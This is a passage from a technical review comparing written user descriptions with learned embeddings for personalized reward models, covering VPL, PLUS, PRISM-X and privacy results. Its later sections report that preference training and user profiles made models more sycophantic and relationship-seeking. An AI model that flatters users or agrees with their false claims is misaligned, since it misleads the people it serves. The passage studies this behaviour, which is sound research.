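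A system could use both the description and the choices, but it then needs a rule for when they conflict. In the same study, when the prompt and the choices pointed to different decisions, Claude was more likely than GPT to follow the prompt. Unless a developer decides which source takes priority, the result may depend on which model the system uses.

### Taste that resists description

All of this assumes that someone could in principle write the right description. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how much of people's taste can be written down. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism, fiction and humour, and built 42 prediction tasks from them. The tasks include predicting which short stories get the most votes on a writing forum and which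 research papers a conference accepts.

For each task, the researchers compared a model restricted to written criteria with one trained on the texts and the choices:

1. Language models searched for criteria that predicted the choices, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning" for stories. A language model scored every text on each criterion, and simple programs checked what they could, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests. A small model learned to combine the scores.
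2. The full model read the text itself as well as the scores, and learned directly from the choices.

The measure is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so guessing gets 0.5. On votes for stories, the written criteria reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria captured about 57% of the full model's advantage over guessing (0.165 of 0.292). Spangher and colleagues call the remainder the articulability gap.

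Written criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law overall, though they fell short by as much as 28% on individual tasks. They captured less in fiction and peer review. Surprisingly, criteria such as misdirection and shareability accounted for about 85% of what the full model could predict about votes for jokes.

The gap of 0.127 between the criteria model and the full model could partly reflect good criteria that the researchers missed or worded badly. They searched until new criteria added almost nothing, and used the rate of new discoveries to estimate how much undiscovered criteria could contribute. They also estimated that a perfect judge would raise the criteria model's score by at most 0.031. Neither contribution is large enough to close the gap. A full model can also raise its score by learning cues unrelated to quality,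 such as the time of posting, so the researchers searched for these cues and removed their influence. Some may have remained, and the researchers don't claim that the whole gap is knowledge people have but can't express.

When two people compared texts on which the models disagreed with texts on which they agreed, they often pointed to clear writing, novelty or a twist at the end. These qualities are hard to define well enough for a judge to score. The models also ranked a set of 22 stories about a necromancer differently. The criteria model's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with rising stakes and a payoff. The full model's top story was a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top story about tenth.

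No reader chose between those two stories, but in 13 of 16 tasks where people had picked from a group of texts, the full model was better than the criteria model at identifying the text they picked. When the two models made different predictions about which papers would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often.

The study measures shared taste, using votes, acceptances and prizes as labels. It deliberately excludes personal preference, which it groups with noise. It also doesn't measure what people say about themselves, because language models derived the criteria from the choices. A paragraph someone wrote about their own taste would probably capture less than these criteria do.

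The distinction makes the result less discouraging for description-conditioned reward models than it seems. A reward model trained on many people's choices can learn their shared taste directly, even if nobody can express it. The description only has to convey how one person differs from everybody else, and "less dialogue than most people like" may be easy to write even when the appeal of a good story is hard to describe. Spangher and colleagues found that the gap tended to be smaller when fewer people took part in each judgement. An individual's taste might therefore be easier to put into words than a crowd's, but a prize committee differs from a single chatbot user, and nobody has run the same comparison on individuals.

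## Written descriptions compared with learned embeddings

A user embedding might capture preferences that are hard to describe, because it is fitted directly to the user's choices. For example, if a user reliably prefers a certain rhythm of prose, the reward model could score answers with that rhythm higher, even if neither the user nor a summarizer could describe it.

Text is readable, portable between models and available from a person with no history. A language model has also already learned a good deal about what "beginner cook" implies, whereas the numbers in an embedding have no meaning until a model is trained on many people's choices.

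Learned embeddings can take much less computation than written descriptions when a reward model scores answers for many people. A model that reads descriptions has to process each answer again for each description, so scoring one answer for 1,000 people takes 1,000 runs. With the weighted sums that Shenfeld and colleagues use, one run scores the answer on a few shared reward functions, and each person's weights are then applied to those scores. If an answer scores 2 on one function and −1 on another, its total is 1.7 for a person with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and −0.4 for a person with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Embeddings don't necessarily save storage. The 512 numbers that represent a user in one common setup take up about 2 kilobytes, while a 100-word summary takes up less than one.

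### Why a summary can beat the history it came from

A summarizer that sees only a person's history can't add information about that person. Write H for the history, Z for the summary and Y for the person's next choice. Because the summary depends on the person only through the history, a result called the data-processing inequality applies:

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; H),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A perfect predictor would therefore do at least as well with the history as with the summary. The same limit applies to an embedding computed from the history.

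Real reward models have to learn from limited data which parts of a history matter. Suppose histories differ in 20 yes-or-no features, only one of which affects the next choice, and the developer has data from five people. Each irrelevant feature has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, or exactly opposing, all five choices, so on average 1.2 of the 19 will look like perfect predictors. A summarizer can leave many of these out because its general knowledge suggests that a taste for short answers will carry over to the next question but an interest in kale probably won't.

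With data from 20 people, the average number of false predictors falls to about 0.00004. The summarizer's judgement then helps much less, and nothing offsets the loss of any useful detail it omits. Summaries should therefore help most when training data are scarce.

### How variational preference learning works

The embedding method that researchers most often compare with text is variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar and colleagues. It turns a few of a person's past choices into a vector z as follows:

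1. A language model converts each past prompt and answer into a list of numbers.
2. A small network combines the numbers for the chosen and rejected answers in each pair.
3. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each pair, merges the pairs into a bell curve over possible values of z. The centre of the curve is the best guess about the person, and its width expresses uncertainty.
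4. The system draws a z from the curve, attaches it to the numbers for a new answer, and passes both to a network that outputs the score.

All these parts learn together. For each new choice, training maximises

log σ( r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z) ) − KL( q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z) ),

averaged over draws of z. The left-hand term is the usual Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. The right-hand term is a penalty that grows as the person's curve, q, moves away from a curve shared by everyone, p. It discourages the encoder from giving every person an arbitrary code.

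The penalty can also make the model ignore differences between people. Suppose z is a single number and the shared curve has centre 0 and width 1. Giving someone a curve with centre 1.5 and width 0.5 adds a penalty of ½(1.5² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) ≈ 1.44. Raising the predicted probability of that person's choice from 50% to 95% improves the log-likelihood by only 0.64. If the penalty counts in full, the model does better by giving everyone the same curve, which is the failure that Kim and Kim describe, so the weight on the penalty matters a great deal.

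The system can use the width of the curve to ask about the pairs that would reduce its uncertainty most. In simulated robot tasks, this method reached the same performance with half as many questions. Poddar and colleagues suggest that it could also work for language models, but they didn't test this.

VPL scored higher than pooled models in its original tests. On UltraFeedback-P-2, which has two types of simulated user, it scored 74.8% with GPT-2 and 76.4% with Llama 2 7B, while the pooled models scored about 50%. On the four-type version, it scored 61.5% with GPT-2, compared with 53.5% for the pooled model.

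However, the past choices in these tests came from a fixed pool of 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. Poddar and colleagues liken this to a survey in which each user answers a few questions from a known list. The encoder can learn what each answer indicates about a user, which is easier than interpreting an arbitrary conversation. This is still a realistic way to use VPL, since a product could ask every new user the same questions.

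### PLUS and VPL on the same data

Nam and colleagues compared VPL with PLUS, their method of training a summarizer and a reward model together. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for reward models with 0.5 billion parameters. The distributional model comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues and also has no information about the user.

| Method | UltraFeedback-P-2 | Cats and dogs | Birds and rabbits | PRISM, known users | PRISM, unseen users |
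|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 58.1 | 44.2 | 49.5 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| Distributional model | 58.5 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| VPL | 58.4 | 100 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 59.1 |
| In-context examples | 59.6 | 100 | 72.5 | 60.1 | 60.6 |
| PLUS, untrained summarizer | 59.9 | 96.2 | 85.8 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| PLUS | 69.4 | 99.8 | 93.7 | 62.9 | 59.7 |
| True type or self-ratings given | 69.1 | 100 | 100 | 62.6 | 62.3 |

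VPL's 58.4% on UltraFeedback-P-2 is far below the result in its own paper. The two versions of the data evidently differ, because the pooled model scored 58.1% here and about 50% in the VPL paper. In this version, the conversations' content also changed between training and testing, so VPL couldn't rely on a familiar list of questions. The comparison is a reasonable test of how VPL handles varied histories, but it is weak evidence of how well VPL works with a questionnaire.

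PLUS also used a 3-billion-parameter summarizer, which the other methods lacked, but size doesn't seem to explain its lead. VPL scored 57.2% and 59.4% with two 3B models, and in-context examples reached only 61.8% with a 7B model and 61.4% with an 8B one.

Nearly all of PLUS's advantage on this dataset came from joint training rather than from the use of text, since summaries from the untrained summarizer did no better than the raw examples. Mentioning in the instructions that users typically care about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions helped less. It raised PLUS from 69.4% to 70.3% and made no difference to the model with in-context examples.

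Text had a much larger advantage when the models were tested on subjects not seen in training. All the personalized models could tell cat lovers from dog lovers almost perfectly, but with bird and rabbit lovers VPL's accuracy fell to 44.8% (margin of error about 10 points), which is consistent with guessing. VPL's vectors only had to separate two groups during training, which gave them no way to represent rabbits. A summary can contain the word "rabbits", so even the untrained summarizer did well. This test is about as favourable to text as possible, because one word captures the whole preference.

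A theoretical result in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) helps explain this kind of failure. Kang studies models that multiply shared features of an answer by personal weights, and proves that they learn efficiently only if the users in the data are varied enough to reveal every feature that could change someone's best answer. For example, if nobody in the data cares about humour, their choices contain no information about which features make an answer funny.

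In theory, variety greatly reduces the loss from recommending inferior answers. The total loss stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs if the condition holds, but otherwise grows at least logarithmically with time for a broad class of learning methods. The proof assumes a fixed set of users, so it doesn't directly cover new users. A model that reads descriptions depends less on this kind of variety, since it can learn about humour from ordinary text.

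### Unseen people in PRISM

The abstract of the PLUS paper claims robust performance with new users. In reward modelling, the main evidence for this comes from the simulated bird and rabbit lovers. The results for real people, reported in an appendix, are evidence against it. On unseen PRISM participants, PLUS scored 3.2 points below the pooled model and 5.6 below the distributional one. Every model that used information about the person did worse than both models that used none.

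Some of these gaps could be due to chance, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with a general claim about new users. Nam and colleagues attribute the problem to PRISM being small relative to the variety of its participants. The pooled model can do well by predicting what most people like, but a personalized model also has to learn what each kind of description implies, and about 1,000 people may be too few for that. VPL did no better than PLUS, so the difficulty isn't specific to text.

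The summaries were more useful to a stronger model, GPT-4o, which predicted new users' preferences correctly 65.9% of the time without a PLUS summary and 72.1% with one. This supports the claim that text summaries can be transferred between models. But GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% both with and without the summary, so switching to GPT-4.1 with no information about the user improved accuracy more than giving GPT-4o a summary.

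### The pooled model on PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe, which writes a persona and selects example choices, alongside three embedding methods: VPL, Group Preference Optimization (GPO) and PAL. GPO predicts choices from numerical representations of earlier ones, and PAL treats each person as a mixture of a few typical users. The table gives accuracy in per cent on their filtered Chatbot Arena and PRISM data, for three sizes of Llama model.

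| Model | Arena, 3B | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 53.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 55.3 | 56.5 | 55.7 |
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | – | 58.3 | 58.2 | – |
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | – | 56.8 | 54.2 | – |
| Pooled model | 69.0 | 68.3 | 71.5 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Pooled model with persona | 69.0 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| Pooled model with persona and examples | 66.6 | 69.7 | 72.2 | 61.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

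The pooled model beat all three embedding methods at every size, but it had far more training data. It doesn't need several choices from each person, so it learned from the unfiltered datasets. The embedding methods needed users with enough choices, which left only 23 training users in the filtered Chatbot Arena data. If those users were typical, they supplied roughly 235 pairs, about a hundredth of the 23,025 available to the pooled model. For PRISM, the corresponding figures are about 6,500 and 43,532. The table is therefore better evidence of how useful it is to train on everybody's data than of whether embeddings represent people well.

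More data probably isn't the whole explanation. In the PRISM experiments in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026), VPL still scored lower than a pooled model on unseen users, 58.8% against 60.2%.

The last three rows compare pooled training with and without SynthesizeMe's text, using the same amount of data. Adding the persona changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero, since the 95% confidence intervals extend about 5 points either side on Chatbot Arena and 1.7 on PRISM. The Chatbot Arena models had little opportunity to learn to use personas, because only 18% of their training examples included one, but the persona didn't help on PRISM either, where 59% did. Ryan and colleagues mainly recommend their method for prompted judges,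 and suggest fine-tuning a pooled model first wherever enough data exist.

### What 530 people preferred

In the part of PRISM-X with human participants, Kirk and colleagues compared models that write answers, not models that score them. The 530 participants compared all four models in each of four rounds, without knowing which model was which. Each round had a different topic: any subject, something they valued, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing.

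The first of the four models was the original Llama 3.1 8B, and the second was the same model after preference training on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third had the same kind of training plus a learned vector for each participant, stored by user ID as in Li and colleagues' method. The fourth was an 8B or 70B Llama with a written profile of the participant in its prompt. For some participants the profile gave only demographic facts, and for others it added a summary that GPT-4o had written from their earlier conversations, ratings and stated wishes.

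| Model | First answer preferred (%) | Rating out of 100, compared with original | Weekly price people would pay, compared with original | Length of first answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM training with individual vectors | 31.8 | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 |
| Pooled PRISM training | 28.5 | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 |
| Original model | 22.0 | – | – | 306 |
| Prompted with a profile | 17.7 | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 |

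Preference training clearly beat prompting with a profile. Individual vectors added only about 1.5 points to the average rating, and the final rankings showed no reliable difference between the two trained models. The vectors had one advantage, since each was learned from the same person's own ratings. But those ratings were two years old, and returning participants may have asked about similar things as before, which pooled training could already have covered.

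The prompted model had no PRISM training, so the table does not establish that vectors work better than text. A fair comparison would train a model on PRISM with written profiles in its input, which the experiment did not do. The profiles were also given to fairly small open models using unoptimized prompts. Richer profiles seem to have helped somewhat, with an average rating of 59 compared with 52 for demographics alone, although the paper calls the differences between versions of the prompted model minimal.

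Length accounts for much of the gap. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose the first answer by 1.57, and the prompted model wrote the shortest answers. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant, while the model with individual vectors kept a significant lead over the original. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the vectors hold preferences that people can't put into words. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because a profile combined with PRISM training might have done just as well.

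Profiles seem to stay accurate for a long time. When participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, and 47% made edits when they had the option, but the edits were mostly small.

Training on preferences also made the models more flattering. GPT-5.4 graded the conversations on 10-point scales, and the two trained models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise), 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking (such as claiming shared experiences), and 0.46 higher for specific, tailored content. With length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.2 points higher, and an extra point of relationship-seeking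 with a rating 1.1 points higher. Together, these two traits would account for about 1.8 points of the trained models' lead of roughly 7 points, and specificity would account for another 2.2. These are correlations, so the split is approximate.

Participants also rated how acceptable they found six ways of personalizing an AI system. Methods that use what people deliberately provide averaged 74 out of 100, and methods that infer preferences without asking averaged 53. Stating preferences and rating answers were the most accepted, while using physiological responses and psychological characteristics were the least. Chat history ranked in between because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control. A written statement and a vector trained on ratings therefore both use the most accepted kinds of data, while a summary inferred from old chats does not, even though it is text.

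### Whether individual vectors add anything

The small benefit from individual vectors in PRISM-X could mean that the vectors were poor or that PRISM has too little data on each person. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked at the personal contribution separately. They write each person's weights as

w = w̄ + δ,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ is the individual's departure from it. Setting every δ to zero after training leaves a pooled model, and the change in accuracy shows how much the personal part was worth.

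The personal part of the model, δ, gave no measurable benefit. The test covered 200 people from Community Alignment with a median of 225 pairs each, far more than PRISM offers. The full model was right on about 67% of new pairs, and removing the personal part changed this by less than 0.1 points. Restricting the test to people with at least 250 pairs made no difference. For unseen users, fitting δ to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and fitting it to more choices only brought accuracy back to that of the shared weights. The personal part did not help on PRISM either.

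Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial preferences to check whether the null result could mean that the method cannot find personal preferences. When they added one to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of choices per person. With invented users who often disagreed, a user's own weights predicted new choices 40 points better than another user's weights did. The method can therefore find strong preferences that its features represent, but it may miss weaker ones or ones that the features leave out. Those features came from a frozen reward model trained to recognise generally good answers, so they may capture little of the detail on which people differ.

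The study also shows that personal weights can easily overfit. LoRe, an earlier method that gives each person a mix of shared reward functions, was right on 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of new ones, below the 64% of the reward model it started from. LoRe's published accuracies were higher, but its developers said privately that a bug in the released data preparation had affected those results.

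Lee and colleagues get a more encouraging result with a method that represents each person as a bell curve, as VPL does, and gives more weight to past choices that seem more informative. If one choice places a person at 2 with a variance of 1, and another places the same person at 0 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is (2/1 + 0/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 1.6, with a variance of 0.8. The method then compares the curve with a set of shared preference types to obtain the person's weights. When the types differ on which of two answers is better, the method makes a less confident prediction.

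On unseen PRISM users, it scored 61.6%, compared with 60.2% for the pooled model. Most of this gain seems to depend on the allowance for uncertainty, since a version trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored 58.1%, below the pooled model. Its predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual frequencies, differing by 2.7 points on average over all PRISM users, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. A written summary has no built-in allowance for uncertainty, and one based on three choices can be worded as confidently as one based on 300.

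The method also takes only 0.6 milliseconds to compute a new person's weights once a model has processed their past choices, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that run an optimization for each person. For a million people, that is about 10 minutes instead of 23 to 32 hours.

Neither study compared its vectors with a written description. Most direct comparisons come from papers that propose a text method and use vectors as baselines, and researchers usually spend more effort on their own method than on the baselines. So it is unclear how the best recent vectors would compare with the best recent descriptions on the same people.

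### Turning a profile into a vector

A system can also use both written descriptions and learned embeddings, as P-GenRM and the ID-based method of Li and colleagues do. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) goes further with BLUE, a recommendation system that uses a vector to train the model that writes the profile.

A small language model reads a person's purchases or reviews and writes a profile. A frozen embedding model then converts the profile into a vector twice, once alone and once with the person's ten most recent interactions. The profile's reward is higher when these vectors are close to the vector of the next item the person chose and far from those of other items.

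When there is only one other item, the main part of this reward equals the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. Suppose the profile's similarity is 0.6 to the chosen item and 0.4 to the other, and the system divides similarities by 0.1 before comparing them. The gap is then 2, and the reward is log σ(2) ≈ −0.13, the same as PLUS would give if its reward model scored the chosen response 2 points higher than the other. BLUE replaces the reward model's scores with similarities between vectors, which take much less computation for a large catalogue.

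A second reward encourages profiles that are useful when read as text. The language model reads the profile it wrote, tries to pick the person's next item from a list, and receives a reward of 1 if it is right. Because the same model writes and reads the profile, it could still use wording that only it understands. A test with an outside reader would guard against this better.

Tan and colleagues trained the profile writer on clothing purchases and tested it on books, electronics, sports goods and local businesses, where it ranked the person's next item better than competing methods. A language model also predicted choices and ratings better from the profiles than from the raw history. It is unclear whether this would work for AI answers. A shop can compute its items' vectors in advance because the items are the same for every customer, but an assistant writes new answers each time. Two answers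 to the same question may also differ too subtly for a general embedding model to tell them apart.

### Choosing by the amount of data

The better choice depends partly on how much the system knows about the person.

| Data on the person | Written description | Learned embedding | What the results favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The person can write one and use it immediately | Only a generic vector is available | A strong pooled model, plus text if the person has a concrete wish about the answers |
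| A few choices | A summary can name a preference that was absent from training, but PLUS did worse than a pooled model on unseen PRISM users | An encoder such as VPL works best when everyone answers the same questions; the method of Lee and colleagues gained 1.4 points on unseen PRISM users | A pooled model as the default, with personal information added only if it improves accuracy on people outside the training data |
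| Hundreds of choices | A summary leaves out details and needs updating; nobody has tested one on AI answers with histories this long | Personal weights added nothing for people with 250 or more pairs in Community Alignment | Undecided, because no study has compared the two on the same long histories |

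## Using the reward model: user control, flattery and privacy

The simplest way to use a description-conditioned reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the user sees only the highest-scoring of several answers. The benefit depends on how closely the scores track what the person wants. If the scores and the person's own ratings follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will on average be about 0.9 standard deviations better than a typical one, compared with 1.8 for a perfect reward model. Selection also magnifies systematic mistakes, so if the model overestimates how much someone likes long answers, the selected answer will tend to be too long.

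Developers can also use the scores to train the assistant. Training a separate assistant for each person would be expensive, so developers usually train one assistant on many people's descriptions, with the description included in the assistant's input too. It learns to write answers that score highly for whatever description it receives, and it no longer needs the reward model after training.

A third option is to give the description itself to another model, which can use it to judge or write answers. This needs no further training, so it works with models whose weights the developer can't change.

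### PLUS summaries in GPT-4 models

Nam and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the summaries that their trained summarizer had written for PRISM participants, and asked the two models to judge which answer each participant had preferred. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

| Conversations | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with summary | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
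| Known users, personal values | 65.7 | 77.25 | 75.5 | 78.7 |
| Known users, controversial topics | 52.2 | 73.0 | 69.1 | 72.3 |
| Unseen users | 65.9 | 72.1 | 74.35 | 74.35 |

The largest gain was on controversial topics, where GPT-4o alone was barely better than guessing. GPT-4.1, also without a summary, did much better on the same topics, so GPT-4o may have been missing something about what most people like. Many of the published summaries describe a preference for detailed, balanced answers, and that preference is common. Giving the judge a different user's summary would show how much of the gain came from information specific to the user.

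GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also answered new questions from unseen users, with and without a summary. The answers written with a summary won 72% to 28% for GPT-4o and 69% to 31% for GPT-4.1. The reward model that reads users' self-ratings, rather than the users, judged these comparisons. It was right 62.3% of the time on unseen PRISM users.

Even if every user preferred the personalized answer, a referee with that accuracy would report a win rate of only 62.3%, provided its mistakes didn't depend on which answer used a summary. The reported win rate is 72%, so either these pairs were easier to judge than PRISM's or the referee was biased towards the kind of answer that summaries produce. Either way, we can't infer from the 72% how many users would have preferred the personalized answer.

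Users might not have liked some of the sample answers. One answer about the drawbacks of cutting welfare benefits began its conclusion "with your preferences in mind" and mentioned how important safety is to the user. Another linked the appeal of cats to the user's appreciation for independence.

### When people judge answers about themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 participants compare pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers, one with nine retrieved facts about the participant and one without. When the model was told to use the facts where relevant, participants preferred the personalized answer in 38.7% of pairs and the plain one in 41.9%. When it was told to use them as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Personalized answers were ahead only under the most cautious instructions, by 43.3% to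 40.6%. The researchers had selected pairs in which the facts made a large difference, so these results don't describe everyday questions.

Automatic judges chose personalized answers much more often than the participants did. On the 291 pairs where participants had a strong preference, they chose the personalized answer 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar reward model, 81.1%. Skywork was also less accurate with the personal facts in its input (52.9%) than without them (58.8%). Using it for best-of-n selection could therefore lead to answers with personal details that users don't want.

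The researchers then trained a small model on the participants' choices. A language model rated each pair on about a dozen features, and logistic regression learned how much each feature mattered. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices made by people who were not in the training data. That is close to the limit, because when participants repeated their strongly held judgements three days later, they picked the same answer 73.9% of the time. The largest weights were on headings and length, followed by whether the stored facts were relevant to the question and whether they justified the answer's assumptions. The weights are the same for everybody, so the model learns when people in general welcome personal details.

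### Reading, correcting and changing the scores

Supporters often argue that text descriptions give users control. Nam and colleagues suggest letting people edit their summaries but did not test this. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes the typical edits as deleting a wrong inference and adding a new wish. Editing gives users control only if they can spot the error, the system keeps the correction, and the correction changes the scores as intended.

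There is fairly good evidence that users can check descriptions of their preferences by reading them. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that shows Instagram and Facebook users some of the interests it has inferred about them. In a review, 393 users judged about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% reflected things they had watched without being interested in them, an error that is hard to detect from behaviour alone. But users can't tell from reading a description how a reward model uses it, especially if joint training has given some words a meaning that differs from their ordinary one.

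A summarizer that rereads the same history may restore a sentence the user deleted. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues store users' additions and removals separately from the system's inferences and give these edits priority until the user changes them.

A researcher could test how editing a user's description affects a reward model by scoring a fixed set of answer pairs before and after the edit and comparing the score gaps. If the edit replaces "likes detailed answers" with "keep it under 100 words", the gap should move towards the shorter answer in pairs that differ in length, and stay about the same in pairs that differ only in humour. Undoing the edit should restore the original scores. The user should then compare the higher-scoring answers from before and after the edit, without knowing which is which.

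Both kinds of pair are necessary, because a model that ignores descriptions would also look stable on the second kind. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), a study of simulated users, changes a persona's appetite for risk and checks whether decisions about risky regional sales change while the choice of phone-case colour stays the same. The researcher also has to be sure that the edit should reverse the choice. When Wang and colleagues swapped the labels on simulated users' past choices, they kept a swapped history only if every user type that was consistent with it would prefer the opposite answer.

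Some studies have run tests like this on recommender systems. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to film-lovers' profiles asking for more or less of something, such as mysteries or films where the dog dies. They then measured the chance that a film with that feature ranked above one without it. When a language model scored the films, requests for more raised this chance by 4.8 percentage points and requests for less lowered it by 2.7. When the system instead ranked films by how similar they were in meaning to the profile, requests for more raised the chance by 6.4 points, but requests for less also raised it, by 4.7, because adding "does not want to see mystery movies" makes a profile more similar to a mystery.

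Guo and colleagues measured the effect of real users' edits and found that, on average, 79.6% of the interests a person added led to a matching video the same day. When a randomized experiment removed the components that act on these additions, same-day delivery fell by 33.5 percentage points. Those components include a dedicated search for matching videos and reserved places near the top of the feed, so the effect depends on much engineering beyond the text. When people removed interests, an improved filter made those interests reappear 11.8% less often than the existing filter did. People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their declared interests and 9.90% of other recommendations, but they watched the matching videos for 10% less time, so stated and revealed preferences can conflict even after a successful edit.

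Neither system scores AI answers. Tests such as RPR show that changing a description can change a reward model's choice, but there seems to be no published study in which people edited their own descriptions and then judged the results.

### How a description can reward flattery

Suppose a reward model's score is quality + w × agreement, where w depends on the user description, and a user makes a false claim. An answer that corrects the claim has a quality of 2 and an agreement of −1, so it scores 2 − w. An answer that goes along with the claim has a quality of 1 and an agreement of 1, so it scores 1 + w. The flattering answer scores higher when w exceeds 0.5. A line in the description such as "appreciates supportive answers" could raise w above 0.5, even if the user wanted a kind tone and not agreement with their mistakes.

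*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect when training with an LLM judge. The researchers had Claude Opus write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning flattery. The supportiveness criteria rewarded answers that "validate their views". They then trained copies of a small Llama model, some on criteria that emphasized a value and others on criteria that favoured its opposite. For all 20 values tested, the model trained to emphasize the value ended up agreeing inappropriately more often, at an average rate of 39.9% compared with 36.9%. The gap grew steadily during training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 3.0 after 1,000. But the researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

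Profiles had a larger effect on models that write answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a particular invented user. Placing that user's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7.0 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A different user's profile made little difference, so the presence of a profile alone doesn't explain the increase. Because the messages were designed to provoke agreement, the increase could be much smaller in ordinary use.

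Other results are mixed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement with the user, but not in Llama 4 Scout. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalized advice was more emotionally supportive but less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. This suggests that warmth and agreement can be separated, which is encouraging for reward model design.

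The choices used for training also affect flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%, a difference of 8.6 points. In Community Alignment, the difference was only 1.5 points. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A summarizer trained on Chatbot Arena choices would probably be more likely to record that someone likes agreement than one trained on Community Alignment. In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings also made models more flattering.

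### Stereotypes and sensitive facts

A summarizer with little evidence about a user may fill the gaps with stereotypes, as a judge given only the user's demographics may. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (*The Personalization Mirage*, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and asked for personalized writing, such as a dating profile or a gift suggestion. On average, the facts didn't support 41.6% of the models' claims about the person (10.5% were stereotypes and 31.1% had no basis at all). The rate was 27% for the most concrete task and 59% for the most imaginative, describing the person's home. A summarizer told to stick to the evidence might do better. Asking models to check their own writing is a poor way to choose between them, because the models that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, though this pattern is uncertain with only 12 models.

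Some inferences are sensitive as well as unsupported. Someone who asks about low-salt recipes and blood-pressure monitors hasn't said that they have high blood pressure. A summary that includes this guess might predict their choices better, and training like that of PLUS would then reward including it. An embedding could contain the same information in a form that nobody can read. The user can find it in a text description, but so can anyone else who obtains the description.

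*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's memory, donated by users. In 96% of cases, the user had not explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember anything. About 28% of entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure. About 7% contained data from specially protected categories, most often health, although OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive information proactively. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators on the legal categories only 74% of the time.

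Most entries (84%) were based directly on what users had said, so the main problem was storing things people had mentioned for another purpose. Dash and colleagues propose a tool that warns users before they send a revealing message and suggests another wording. The rewording prevented the sensitive inference in over 94% of cases. Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training a personalized reward model. Either step could also remove useful information, such as a health condition that may well affect which recipe is best.

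### Outdated descriptions

An outdated description can also prevent its own correction. If it includes a preference for short answers, the assistant will mostly offer short ones, and the user's choices among them can't show that they now want more detail. Occasionally offering an answer that doesn't fit the description would help detect the change.

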